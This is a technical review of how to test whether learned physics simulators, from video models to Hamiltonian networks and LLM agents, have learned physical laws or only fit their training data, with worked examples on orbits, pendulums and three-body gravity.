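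Finally, Kang and colleagues tested much farther from their training data than the pendulum study did. Their fastest balls moved 50 percent faster than any in training, and their smallest had less than half the smallest training radius. The new pendulums were at most 17 percent longer or 14 percent shorter than those in training. A pendulum's period depends on the square root of its length, so the new periods were at most about 8 percent longer or 7 percent shorter. Wan2.2's success is good evidence that it did not copy the nearest training case, but it does not show how the model would handle a pendulum 5 metres long. Neither study varied pretraining, information, motion and distance from the training data separately, so the contribution of each is uncertain.

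### General video models in late 2026

Both studies trained models on one narrow kind of scene. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight general video models, which had not been trained this way, on 40 tasks from mechanics, optics and other areas of physics. They gave each model a first image and a description of the experiment, then measured quantities such as distances and periods in 1,280 generated videos. The best model, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100, and the eight models averaged 39.

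A coherent video with entirely wrong physics can still score up to 15 points for visual consistency. On free fall, where the distance fallen should grow with the square of the time, every video passed the visual consistency check, but the models averaged only 26.6 and the best reached 34.5. They did better on a pendulum swinging at large angles, with a top score of 79.9. Small differences between models mean little, because rankings of video pairs based on the physics scores matched a human judge's only 52 percent of the time, while two human judges agreed 57 percent of the time.

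Wan2.2 scored 35.7 overall. After fine-tuning, the same model predicted the hanging object's position to within a pixel on average. Before fine-tuning, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, so their success with pendulums depended on the added training.

Researchers can't easily tell whether general models fail by imitating training cases, because nobody outside the companies that built them knows exactly what the training videos contained. *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested three openly available models for a related pattern by requesting unusual values of gravity, bounciness and other quantities. A model that imitated training cases should have produced the nearest common value. In two of the models, the value instead depended mainly on the random seed, the number that fixes the noise from which a diffusion model starts. Many of the videos showed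 no measurable motion, and the plain test scenes probably looked little like the models' training data.

A separate test suggests that carrying the state forward is a common weakness. In *Motion Without State*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had nine general models generate videos of a ball rolling from rest along a track with a barrier higher than its starting point. Without a push, the ball cannot cross the barrier because it would need more energy than it started with, yet it crossed in 43 of 49 videos. Its speed changed with the slope beneath it but hardly reflected how far it had already climbed or fallen. Three of the four models tested with different clip lengths also stretched the motion to fill the clip, so the same scene implied gravity about six to seven times stronger in a three-second video than in an eight-second one.

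## Which failures disappear when physics is built into the model

A simulator can fail for several reasons at once, and its predictions alone often don't show which reason matters. One way to find out is to add a single piece of physics to the model, change nothing else, and see which failure disappears. Xu, Heiden and colleagues did this by switching a robot simulator from world coordinates to robot-centred ones. The added structure can be fairly weak. Liu and colleagues only shortened their transformer's input to two positions, and its activations came to resemble a force computation more than an ellipse fit.

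Two stronger assumptions, that energy stays constant and that force is proportional to the strength of gravity, fix different failures.

### Learning an energy and deriving the motion

Hamiltonian mechanics describes a system by a single function H(q, p) of position q and momentum p. For most mechanical systems without friction, H is the energy. The motion follows from its slopes:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

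dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For the mass on a spring used earlier, H = (q² + p²)/2. The slope of H is p with respect to p and q with respect to q, so the position changes at the rate p and the momentum at the rate −q.

A Hamiltonian network takes in q and p and outputs one number, the learned energy. Standard training software computes the slopes of that output, and the two equations turn them into rates of change. Training compares these rates with the ones in the data, so nobody has to supply any energy values. Along the predicted motion, the learned energy changes at the rate

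dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

This holds whatever the network has learned. The true energy stays constant only to the extent that it matches the learned one.

These equations describe continuous motion, but a simulator advances in time steps, and a crude stepping rule can break energy conservation. Euler's method, the simplest rule, multiplies the current rates of change by the time step Δt and adds the result to the state. For the spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + Δt². With Δt = 0.1, the energy grows by 1 percent per step and is about 440 million times too large after 2,000 steps, even though the energy function is exactly right.

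A symplectic update avoids this. The most common one, leapfrog, applies when the energy splits into a kinetic part T(p) and a potential part V(q):

p(half) = p − (Δt/2) · ∂V/∂q, with the slope taken at q

q(new) = q + Δt · ∂T/∂p, with the slope taken at p(half)

p(new) = p(half) − (Δt/2) · ∂V/∂q, with the slope taken at q(new)

Each line changes either the position or the momentum, by an amount that depends only on the other. On a plot of momentum against position, such a change slants a patch of states without changing its area. The earlier spring simulator was not symplectic, because it enlarged its state by 0.1 percent per step and therefore enlarged every area by 0.2 percent.

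For the spring, leapfrog keeps p² + (1 − Δt²/4)q² exactly constant. With Δt = 0.1, the true energy varies by at most 0.25% and never drifts. More generally, if the energy function is smooth and the steps are small, leapfrog very nearly conserves a slightly modified version of the energy for extremely long times.

The guarantee fails if the learned energy does not split into T and V. Kemunto and colleagues applied leapfrog to a Hamiltonian network without that split, and after 100 time units the pendulum's energy drift was 2.7 times as large as with a standard non-symplectic method.

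### Three-body gravity over 2,000 steps

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of conservation on simulations of three bodies that attract one another. They trained five models of about the same size on single steps, then ran each for 2,000 steps, 100 times the training horizon. The first was an unstructured network that predicts the next state. The second and third added a training penalty for changing the true energy, with weights of 1 and 100. The fourth was a neural ODE, a network that outputs rates of change, which a numerical method uses to compute the next state. The fifth was a symplectic model, which combines a learned energy function with leapfrog integration.

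The table gives the median energy drift as a multiple of the starting energy, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the number of rollouts, out of 192, that overflowed numerically.

| Model | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | Overflowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 2.6 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 61 |
| Weak energy penalty | 3.3 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 123 |
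| Strong energy penalty | 0.011 | 0.33 | 56 | 115 to over 10,000 | 0 |
| Neural ODE | 0.08 | 1,800 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 0 |
| Symplectic | 0.40 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 0 |

Only the symplectic model stayed below 10,000 in every rollout. Wang and colleagues call it bounded, but its drift of 7.1 means that its true energy was off by about 710 percent, and the drift was still rising between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Leapfrog kept the rollouts from blowing up, but the predicted positions were still too inaccurate to be usable. Their normalised error at the end was between 10 and 14, whereas always predicting the average position would have scored 1 if the normalisation is the one used elsewhere in the paper.

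For short forecasts, the strong penalty and the neural ODE were clearly better, although the strong penalty had an unfair advantage because it used the true energy formula, which the symplectic model never received. But a penalty only shapes the network during training, on states from the training data, and nothing holds the energy constant once a rollout has left those states, whereas leapfrog still applies at every step. Bukowski and colleagues nudged predictions towards a learned energy during the rollout and found that this was not a guarantee either.

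### Energy conservation or acceleration

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* that the advantage of Hamiltonian networks over ordinary ones comes mostly from second-order structure, not from conserving energy. In a model with this structure, position changes only through velocity, and forces change only the velocity. Splitting the energy into kinetic and potential terms builds this structure into a Hamiltonian network. A neural ODE can have it without conserving energy if the network predicts only the acceleration and the rate of change of position is set equal to the velocity.

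They tested this on chains of pendulums and on pendulums with springs in place of rods, using rollouts 20 times as long as those in training. Second-order structure brought the performance of neural ODEs much closer to that of Hamiltonian networks. The gap disappeared for the spring pendulums, which were described in ordinary x and y coordinates. It remained for the chains, which were described by joint angles. In those coordinates, the formula for the energy is much simpler than the one for the accelerations, and is probably easier to learn. Training a neural ODE to be nearly symplectic, without giving it an energy function, brought no real benefit. Christou and colleagues' results on filmed pendulums are consistent with these findings, since learning accelerations directly worked almost as well as learning an energy.

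The objection also applies to the five-model comparison. The symplectic model splits energy into kinetic and potential terms, which also gives it second-order structure, while the neural ODE learned rates of change without either restriction. The neural ODE could have diverged because it lacked symplectic structure or because it lacked second-order structure.

Gruver and colleagues also report that Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than neural ODEs with the same rollout error. Later results differ, at least for simple systems. Kemunto and colleagues compared a Hamiltonian network with an ordinary one on a pendulum. Both used the same data and numerical method and had nearly the same number of weights, and neither had second-order structure. The ordinary network's squared error on the rates of change was only 1.8 times as large as the Hamiltonian network's, but after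 100 time units its energy drift was 42 times as large. Its larger rollout error explains only part of that difference. Relative to the typical error in the state, the Hamiltonian network's energy drift was about a tenth of the ordinary network's on the pendulum and about a third in a similar test on planetary orbits.

The two findings may be compatible. Suppose the slopes of the learned energy are wrong by at most δ in a region of width L. The gap between learned and true energy can then vary by at most δL across that region. The learned energy is constant along the rollout, so the error in the true energy cannot exceed δL while the rollout stays there. Gruver and colleagues derive the only general limit for models without a conserved energy, and it grows in proportion to time. A single pendulum keeps retracing the same curve, and the energy error of Kemunto and colleagues' Hamiltonian network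 did level off. A chain of pendulums has many more possible states, so its rollout may keep reaching new ones, and its energy error would then keep growing for much longer.

A separate experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They fitted simple linear models to the forces in systems of coupled oscillators. All the models predicted forces and so shared second-order structure, but only some derived the forces from an energy function. The researchers then added a small swirling component to the training forces. This component does net work around a closed loop, so no energy function can produce it. Without it, the energy error was tiny for both kinds of model (0.0007 with an energy function and 0.002 without). When the added component was largest, the error rose to 4.30 for the unrestricted models and stayed near 0.0008 for the others. Conservation therefore seems to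 help by excluding this kind of error, which noisy data or an imperfect fit can introduce.

Yalovetzky and colleagues learned a split energy from video of a pendulum and varied only the integration method, comparing leapfrog with Euler's method. After 30 steps, the average error in the angle was 0.46 radians with leapfrog and 1.29 with Euler, which is slightly worse than always predicting the mean angle. Euler's method is a weak baseline, though, as the spring example shows, and a more accurate non-symplectic method would have been a fairer comparison. For two bodies orbiting each other, the symplectic model had a position error of 0.42, while two ordinary predictors given the same inputs had errors of 0.15 and 0.18.

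### Energy conservation under friction

With friction, the spring's momentum follows

dp/dt = −q − γp

where γ sets the strength of the friction. The energy then changes at the rate −γp², so it falls whenever the mass is moving.

A Hamiltonian network cannot represent the motion of a damped spring. Every trajectory of the spring ends at rest at the same equilibrium point. Because the network's learned energy is constant along each trajectory, every state would need the same energy as the resting state. The network computes motion from the gradient of this energy, so if the energy were the same everywhere, it would predict no motion. A network can come close to the data over a short clip, but not over the whole decay.

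Wang and colleagues added drag to their gravity system. The true energy fell at a rate of 0.033 under weak drag and 0.091 under strong drag, while the energy-conserving models lost almost no energy. The usual remedy is to keep the Hamiltonian part and add a learned friction term, which gives a port-Hamiltonian model. In this test, the port-Hamiltonian model lost energy at rates of 0.014 and 0.063, which was still too slow. On a simulated double pendulum with friction, its rate of energy loss was within about 3 percent of the true rate.

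In Gruver and colleagues' experiments on damped pendulums, a neural ODE with second-order structure matched a Hamiltonian network with an added force term, using far fewer weights. They also tested simulated walking and hopping robots, which gain energy from motors and lose it in contact with the ground. Plain Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary neural ODEs on every robot, because assuming constant energy made even the training data hard to fit. Second-order structure still helped on the robots because it holds even when energy changes.

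### Gravity that repels

A model that conserves energy can still follow the wrong law. Wang and colleagues trained models on attractive gravity, where the coupling G is positive, then set G to −0.5, −1 and −1.5, which makes the bodies repel each other. The symplectic model received G as an input, but its bodies still moved more as they would under attraction than under repulsion. Nothing in its training had linked negative values of G to positive ones.

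The researchers then built in that link by making the potential energy proportional to G:

V(q, G) = G · U(q)

F = −G · ∂U/∂q

The network learns only U, which describes how the interaction depends on the bodies' positions. Reversing the sign of G reverses every force, whatever U the network has learned. Wang and colleagues call this design a factored coupling.

The factored symplectic model followed the repulsive law at all three couplings, with a normalised squared error between 0.03 and 0.18, compared with about 2.7 for the unfactored version. The force reverses because of the model's design, so the reversal is not evidence that the network learned anything about negative G. The network still had to get the size of the forces right in states that repulsion produces. These tests lasted only 150 steps, or 0.3 time units, which probably gave the bodies little time to move beyond the distances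 seen in training.

A separate comparison crosses the two kinds of structure:

| | Coupling not factored | Coupling factored |
|---|---|---|
| **No energy conservation** | drift over 10,000; does not follow the reversal | drift over 10,000; follows the reversal (error 0.35) |
| **Symplectic** | drift 3.9; does not follow the reversal | drift 1.7; follows the reversal (error 0.08) |

The drift was measured over 2,000 steps of ordinary attractive gravity. Conservation stabilised the rollout but did not help with the changed law, while factoring helped with the changed law but did not stabilise the rollout. The evidence for the top right cell is the weakest. It comes from a graph network, which differs from the models in the neighbouring cells in more than the factoring, and Wang and colleagues caution elsewhere in the paper that they had not verified the network's accuracy over short rollouts.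 The linear models of coupled oscillators provide a cleaner comparison. At a negative coupling absent from training, the factored models had an error of about 0.0035, compared with about 0.985 for the unrestricted models.

Training on more trajectories under attractive gravity made the unfactored symplectic model worse at predicting repulsion. Its error under repulsion rose from 0.76 with 32 training trajectories to 2.67 with 512. The model fitted attraction well at every training-set size, and the extra trajectories seem only to have made it more specific to attraction. The factored model handled the switch to repulsion with as few as 32 trajectories. Training on both signs of G also let an unstructured network handle repulsion, since repulsion was then in its training data, but its long rollouts still diverged.

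Factoring works only if the network cannot bypass it. When the model had an unrestricted second path for computing forces, that path supplied about 42 percent of the force, and the model performed poorly on the reversal. Penalising the second path during training almost eliminated its share, and the error fell from 0.43 to 0.09. Factoring also helps only with the quantity it covers. The model had no advantage over the others when the masses were outside their training range.

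### A wrong assumption that fits the training data

The factored model reverses the force when G changes sign because its design assumes that force is proportional to G. To see what happens when that assumption is false, Wang and colleagues created an artificial law in which the force depends on G², so changing the sign of G has no effect.

| True force depends on | Built-in assumption | Error under training conditions | Error after reversing G |
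|---|---|---|---|
| G | G | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| G² | G | 0.014 | 0.343 |
| G² | G² | 0.013 | 0.022 |

The wrong assumption, that the force is proportional to the coupling G, fitted the training conditions almost as well as the right one, that it is proportional to G². However, it predicted that the force reverses when G becomes negative, which does not happen. The two laws give the same force at G = 1, so data near that value cannot distinguish them. Data over a wide range of positive G would, because doubling G doubles the force under the wrong law and quadruples it under the right one. But no amount of data with positive G can distinguish a force proportional to G from one proportional to its absolute value.

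A wrong assumption is less dangerous when it causes large errors under training conditions. When the true force involved all three bodies at once and the model allowed only forces between pairs, the error under those conditions was 0.43, large enough for anyone checking the model to notice.

### Newton's laws of motion and 30 years of planetary data

Sometimes only general laws need to be built in, and the specific force law can be recovered from the data. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) did this for gravity in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They used NASA's record of the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at 30-minute intervals. They trained a graph network on 30 years of this data, about one orbit of Saturn, and tested it on the next three years.

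One small network computes the force between two bodies from their displacement and a number attached to each. The design builds in two of Newton's laws of motion: the forces on the two bodies are always equal and opposite, and each body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its number, which therefore acts as its mass. The network learned these masses, relative to the Sun's, along with the force. The researchers also rotated the data at random during training to make the network less likely to treat any direction as special.

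The network alone was a mediocre simulator. On the test years, the squared relative error in acceleration averaged about 0.2 percent, which corresponds to a typical error of 4 to 5 percent, and its rollouts departed from the true orbits after several months. But a search for short formulas that reproduced the learned forces tried more than a hundred million candidates and rated this one best:

F = −G M₁M₂ r / |r|³

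This is Newton's law of gravitation. The same kind of search produced nonsense when applied to Vafa and colleagues' transformer. One important difference is that the search here ran on a component that could depend on only two bodies at a time and whose output acted as a force, and the transformer had no such component.

The formula forecast the orbits better than the network it came from. A short formula cannot reproduce the network's small errors at each distance, so fitting one removes many of them. The researchers then kept the formula and refitted the masses, which reduced their average error from 9.1 to 1.6 percent. With these masses, the forecasts were as good as those from Newton's law with the true masses. The worst mass estimates were for bodies that hardly affect any other body in the data, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons.

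Lemos and colleagues state that the discovery depended on building in the two laws of motion and the symmetry of space. They also used logarithmic distances and forces, which made it easier to learn a force that varies over many orders of magnitude. They argue that the formula should hold even for the motion of galaxies, but that the network is accurate only for inputs like its training data. They compared the two on orbits from the same solar system as the training data.

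## How to design a test that separates a learned law from a good fit

A simulator could be trained on Liu and colleagues' orbits, which have semi-major axes (a) from 0.5 to 2 and eccentricities (e) from 0 to 0.8. As in their tests, it would receive 50 positions, 0.2 time units apart, and generate the next 50. A planet's distance from the star varies between a(1 − e) and a(1 + e), so distances in the training orbits range from 0.1 to 3.6.

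The simulator forecasts held-out orbits well. Its developers want to know whether it has learned the law of gravity.

### Why a random split misses the failure

The usual test sets aside a random share of the trajectories before training and measures the error on them afterwards. All of these trajectories stay within a distance of 3.6 from the star. A simulator whose force is exact up to that distance but repulsive beyond it would get a perfect score, however many trajectories were held out.

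A method that contains no law can also score well on a random split. Three numbers determine each of these orbits: its size, its eccentricity and the direction of its long axis. A million training orbits, evenly spread, would cover 100 values of each number. Suppose a lookup table replays the stored orbit closest to the one in its input. For a nearly circular orbit of radius 1, the stored orbit's radius would typically be off by about 0.004. At the end of the trajectory, after three turns around the star, the replayed planet would be only about 0.1 units from its correct position.

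Otness and colleagues recommend including such a lookup, called a nearest-neighbour method, in every evaluation of a learned simulator. They distinguish narrow problems, where a few numbers determine the starting state, from wide ones, where many do. Fluid flowing past one round obstacle is a narrow problem in their tests, because the obstacle's position and radius determine the whole flow. The lookup did better than most of the neural networks on narrow problems like this. With four obstacles, the lookup and the small networks did worse, and only larger networks kept roughly the same accuracy. The fluid obeyed the same equations in both cases, so the choice of starting conditions alone changed which method looked best. The orbits are also a narrow problem by this definition.

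Splitting the data by range instead of at random can reverse the ranking of two models. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives an example with Kepler's third law, which links a planet's period to the size of its orbit and the mass of its star. The models were trained on 1,881 real planets within 0.5 AU of their stars, then predicted the periods of 481 planets at up to 20 AU. On planets like those in training, a neural network given logarithms as input had an error of 4.7 percent and a straight-line fit had 7.6 percent, so a random split would have favoured the network. On the distant planets, the network's error was 58 percent and the line's was 14 percent. The line had recovered an exponent of 1.493 for the size of the orbit, close to the law's 1.5.

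### Test sets that change one thing at a time

A better protocol defines each test set by what is new in it:

| Test set | Semi-major axis | Eccentricity | Distance from the star |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Larger orbits, familiar distances | 2.2 to 2.8 | 0 to 0.2 | 1.76 to 3.36 |
| More stretched orbits, familiar distances | 1.2 to 1.8 | 0.85 to 0.9 | 0.12 to 3.42 |
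| Larger orbits, new distances | 3 to 4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.2 to 6.4 |
| Larger and more stretched orbits | 2.2 to 2.8 | 0.85 to 0.9 | 0.22 to 5.32 |
| Escape from a distance of 1 | none | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1 and up, without limit |

The two sets with familiar distances are the most informative. Gravity depends only on distance, so a simulator that computes the force accurately at distances between 0.1 and 3.6 should do about as well on them as on ordinary orbits. A lookup table or a network that interpolates between training orbits should do worse.

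Any orbit that exceeds the upper limits on both size and eccentricity must reach beyond 2 × 1.8 = 3.6, so it always reaches new distances. The table therefore includes larger orbits of ordinary eccentricity that also reach new distances. Without them, we could not tell whether a failure on the joint set came from the distances alone.

Christou and colleagues unintentionally illustrate this. In one group of tests, their relative-coordinate model had an error of 67.4 AU² on a set labelled as extrapolation in eccentricity and 66.8 AU² on the companion set, labelled as interpolation. Nearly all of the error must therefore have come from something the two sets had in common, rather than from a failure to handle more stretched orbits. The same model's error on its original test set was only 0.20 AU², but these tests changed several things at once.

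*Dynamical and Optimization Trade-offs of Levi–Civita Coordinates for Learned Close-Encounter Dynamics* (2026) gives a good example of how to rule out extrapolation as the explanation for a result. Its main experiments used training eccentricities up to 0.96 and test eccentricities up to 0.99. Another comparison added 0.99 to the training set and used test orbits with eccentricities between the trained values.

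The ranges of a test set describe only its true orbits, so the developers should also record which states each rollout visits. The position and velocity at each step give the energy and angular momentum, which determine the size and eccentricity of the planet's current orbit. Size, eccentricity and distance together show when a rollout first leaves the training support. For example, the planet launched at 1.3 starts at a familiar distance and speed but passes 3.6, the edge of the training distances, after about 6 time units. If the simulator receives 50 positions as input, the planet has already crossed that boundary before the forecast begins. If it receives 10, the planet is still at 1.7, and the simulator has to predict the crossing.

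Plotting the acceleration implied by single-step predictions against distance from the star is also useful. Subtracting the straight-line motion from the predicted position leaves a shift, and dividing that shift by the squared time step gives the approximate acceleration. For this simulator, the shift should be about 0.04 towards the star at a distance of 1, and 0.0025 at a distance of 4. If it falls to zero and changes sign somewhere beyond 3.6, the simulator will repel distant planets, and the plot shows this without a long rollout.

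Larger orbits also take longer, so testing a whole orbit requires a longer rollout. At a semi-major axis of 4, one orbit takes 50 time units, or about 250 steps. Running ordinary orbits for the same number of steps shows how much of the error comes from rollout length.

### Rotation and scaling

Some tests compare a simulator's rollouts with each other, so they need no true trajectory. Gravity has no preferred direction, so rotating the starting positions by 90 degrees about the star should rotate the whole rollout by 90 degrees. The rotation error is the average distance between the rollout from the rotated start and a rotated copy of the original rollout.

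A pass would be weak evidence here, and a failure stronger evidence, because this simulator's training orbits already point in every direction. The developers could make the test harder by training a second copy on orbits whose long axes all lie within a quarter of the circle. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), ordinary networks trained without rotated examples had single-step errors 12.7 times larger in unfamiliar orientations in two dimensions and 17.2 times larger in three. A network with rotational symmetry built in had the same error in every orientation, but it would have passed this test whatever it had learned.

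Reflection is probably a harder test here, as it was for Christou and colleagues' networks. Liu and colleagues' recipe sets up every orbit the same way and then rotates it, and rotation cannot reverse the direction of travel.

A simulator can pass both tests with the wrong law. The false force that repels distant planets has the same symmetry as gravity. Scaling is a stricter test because it depends on how the force changes with distance. Suppose r(t) is an orbit, and define a larger one by

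s(t) = λ r(t/λ^1.5)

Each time derivative brings out a factor of 1/λ^1.5. The new velocity is therefore 1/√λ times the old one, and the new acceleration is 1/λ² times the old one:

d²s/dt² = (1/λ²) · d²r/dt² = −(1/λ²) · GM r/|r|³

Newton's law requires the acceleration at s to be

−GM s/|s|³ = −GM λr/(λ³|r|³) = −(1/λ²) · GM r/|r|³

The two agree, so s(t) is also an orbit around the same star. With λ = 4, distances quadruple, speeds halve and times become 8 times as long.

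Making an orbit 4 times larger makes its period 8 times longer. Because 8 is a whole number, every eighth position in the large orbit's rollout should be 4 times the corresponding position in the small orbit's rollout. The training data covers semi-major axes from 0.5 to 2, so scaling an orbit from 0.5 to 2 keeps it within the training range, while scaling one from 2 to 8 takes it far outside. A simulator that passes the first comparison and fails the second has a rule that works only over a limited range.

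The developers must calculate the input positions on the larger orbit, at the usual spacing of 0.2 time units, rather than multiply the 50 recorded positions by 4. Multiplying them would quadruple the speed instead of halving it. A planet on a circle of radius 1 would then start at a distance of 4 with a speed of 4, far above the escape speed there of 0.71.

Another test based on the same relation is to plot orbital period against orbit size for many rollouts on logarithmic axes. Under Newton's law the slope is 1.5. If the force grew in proportion to distance, as with a spring, every orbit would have the same period and the slope would be zero.

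Shikhman's package includes a general version of the scaling test. The user must supply a valid transformation, because even a perfect simulator would fail the test if the exponent were wrong.

### A sudden push

A good ellipse fitter passes the rotation and scaling tests, because a rotated or scaled ellipse is still an ellipse and the fitter can infer the planet's timing from its past positions. To distinguish the fitter from a force-based simulator, a test needs a case where continuing the past orbit gives the wrong prediction.

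Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 receives a push that raises its speed from 1 to 1.2 without changing its direction. It moves onto an ellipse with a semi-major axis of 1.79 and an eccentricity of 0.44. Both orbits lie well inside the training ranges, so only the switch between them is new. The simulator's input is 48 positions from the circle and 2 from after the push.

At those last two positions the planet is 1.009 and 1.034 from the star, so a fitted ellipse that weights all 50 points equally is still almost a circle. About 37 steps after the push, the true planet is 2.57 from the star, while the fitted one is still about 1 from it. A force-based simulator needs only the last two positions and follows the new orbit.

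The developers can then vary how many positions from after the push they include in the input. The force-based simulator should be accurate from the start, whereas the ellipse fitter should improve gradually as new positions replace old ones. If the early forecasts follow an orbit between the circle and the new ellipse, the simulator is probably averaging over both orbits.

A network can fail this test for reasons unrelated to fitting ellipses. No training trajectory contained a sudden change of speed, so the unfamiliar history could disrupt the network in some other way. Repeating the forecast without the positions from before the push shows whether they caused the error, provided the network also forecasts ordinary orbits well from short inputs. Training with noisy positions also encourages a network to combine several of them, so even one that computes forces could take a few steps to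 adjust to the push. Passing the test is not conclusive either, because an ellipse fitter that gives more weight to recent positions would do better than a simple one.

All of these predictions follow from the physics. Christou and colleagues ran rotation and reflection tests on orbit models and got the mixed results described earlier. Nobody seems to have published a scaling or push test of a learned orbit simulator. Li and colleagues probably came closest to a push test when they changed the shaking of a hanging lamp partway through.

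### Baselines and controls

A simulator's raw error means little by itself, because it can be lower on unfamiliar orbits for reasons unrelated to learning. A model with no gravity, which extends the planet's last motion in a straight line, is off by about 11 units after 10 time units on a circle of radius 1. On a circle of radius 8, it is off by only 0.8, because distant planets move slowly and their paths curve gently. The developers should therefore divide the simulator's error by the straight-line model's error on the same orbits.

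A simple numerical integrator that uses the true law and the simulator's own time step is at the other extreme. If it also fails on orbits that pass very close to the star, the learned simulator's failure there is weak evidence against the law it learned. Otness and colleagues used integrators to measure how much accuracy a model loses by having to learn the law. On the mass on a spring, a standard fourth-order method typically had a larger error than a small network only when its steps were 64 times longer than the reference steps.

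Another control is to give a copy of the simulator the planet's true velocity as well as its position. If this copy succeeds where the original fails, the original probably has trouble inferring the state. The developers can also reset the simulator to the true state before every prediction, which removes accumulated error. When Christou and colleagues supplied true images of a pendulum at each step, the baseline network's angle error was 0.10 radians, compared with 0.88 when it ran on its own output. True images correct both the estimate of the state and the prediction of its change, so this comparison cannot separate those two sources of error.

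One training run is not enough, because errors can vary widely between runs, as they did for Christou and colleagues' plain network. Developers should report every run, count rollouts that blow up as failures instead of leaving them out of the average, and compare networks of equal size. Christou and colleagues built a generic add-on of almost the same size as their pairwise geometry (1.191 million weights against 1.190 million) to check that the geometry's gain did not come from the extra weights. Over 12 rotations and five training runs, the average error was 0.24 AU² with the generic add-on and 0.11 AU² with the geometric one, which did better in four of the five runs.

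The developers can also check the tests by writing a small ellipse fitter, a lookup table and an integrator whose force is wrong beyond 3.6, then running all three through the protocol. If a test gives the ellipse fitter and the true law the same score, it cannot show which of the two a network has learned.

### Chaotic systems and missing information

Three bodies that attract one another usually move chaotically. Suppose small errors grow tenfold every 5 time units. A simulator with exactly the right law and a starting error of one millionth would have an error of 1 after 30 time units. Reducing the starting error to one billionth would only delay this until 45 time units. A large final error is therefore no evidence against the law the simulator learned.

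A simpler version of Bangera and Gupta's comparison is to run the true law twice, with the second starting state displaced by about the learned simulator's single-step error. If the learned rollout diverges from the first run much faster than the second run does, chaos does not explain the difference. Single-step errors measured from true states are also useful, because chaos has little time to amplify them. In a chaotic system, rotation and scaling tests need short rollouts, because even rounding errors eventually separate two runs that should match. Conservation checks still apply, because chaos does not cause violations of conservation laws.

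In some tests, two systems can produce the same input and then move differently, so no simulator can predict both correctly. For example, two positions of a planet are not enough to determine the mass of its star. Three are enough if the measurements are precise. At a distance of 1 from a star with GM = 1, gravity bends the path by 0.04 between steps, and a star twice as heavy bends it by 0.08. But with noise of 0.1 in each position, the error in the measured bend is about 0.24, which is too large to distinguish the two stars from three positions.

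Christou and colleagues tested two networks on a pendulum that was 1.5 times longer than in training but looked the same length in the images. Both networks had learned the motion from decoded images, one through an energy function and the other by predicting accelerations without constraint. The unconstrained network had the lower angle error, 0.68 radians against 0.97, but its energy drifted more than three times as much. Neither network could have inferred the true length from the images, so the lower error does not show that the unconstrained network had learned a better law. When a test depends on a quantity missing from the model's inputs, developers should either supply it or leave the test out.

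### Asking an AI agent for an explicit law

Researchers can also ask an AI agent to write down a hidden rule, instead of inferring it from behaviour as the protocol does. For *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as forces that periodically reverse, invisible masses or a constant drift in one direction. A language model chooses the starting positions and speeds of test particles, receives noisy measurements of their motion, and revises its hypothesis over up to 16 rounds. It then submits a law as a short program with up to five adjustable numbers, along with a written explanation.

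A model passes a world if the program predicts held-out particles with a normalised squared error below 0.1 and another language model gives the explanation at least 9 points out of 10. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 percent of the worlds on a single attempt and 50 percent at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22 percent on a single attempt and 36 percent at least once in five, although its predictions were more accurate on average. Newer models have since overtaken both.

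Anyone can evaluate an explicit law at a distance of 100, check its symmetries on paper and see which quantities it leaves out, whereas the inductive bias probe has to retrain a network to find out what the network extrapolates from. But a formula can be a heuristic too. In one world, the force fell off more slowly than an inverse-square law. An agent submitted an inverse-square law, and its mean squared error on held-out particles was only 0.0005. A test of predictions alone would have passed the attempt, but it failed because the explanation earned 5 points out of 10. The held-out particles evidently did not go where the two laws differ much, which is the same weakness as in a random split of orbits.

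A program can also find the right law and still fail the test. In a world with ordinary inverse-square attraction, four of GPT-5.5's five attempts found the right force but failed on a particle heading straight through the centre, because they handled the infinite force there badly. One program threw the particle 252 units away. Held-out starts should therefore include both ordinary and extreme cases, scored separately.

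The agents' own experiments sometimes failed for lack of controls. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 concluded that a particle's inertia did not affect its acceleration, because it had never varied the inertia while keeping everything else fixed. In another world, a run measured only short stretches of motion and missed that the force changed over time. A second run of the same model measured for longer and found the right law.

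*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a useful check for false discoveries. Alongside scenes that each change one physical law, it has a scene with ordinary physics and a decorative tile that doesn't affect motion. Any strange law an agent reports in that scene is false.

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) lets agents carry lessons from earlier experiments into later ones, and includes three of the DiscoverPhysics worlds. It evaluates the agents on configurations kept apart from those used for experiments, so an agent cannot reuse a memorised answer. However, if both sets come from the same family of configurations, the evaluation has the same limits as a random split. The paper's separate test of transfer from easier to harder physics puzzles is more demanding. On one hard puzzle, lessons from easier ones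 raised the success rate from 11 to 44 percent.

### What each pattern of results leaves open

Few results from the orbit protocol have only one explanation, and a second test can often narrow them down:

| Result | Explanations it leaves open | A test that helps to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate on a random split, but no better than the lookup table | memorised orbits; a learned law on a problem that is too easy | new orbits at familiar distances |
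| Worse on new orbits at familiar distances | interpolation between training orbits; a learned force that wrongly depends on speed; orbits that are hard for any method | an integrator with the true law and the same time step |
| Accurate up to a distance of 3.6, wrong beyond it | a force that is right only in the training range; a network that cannot handle large coordinates | a plot of the implied force against distance |
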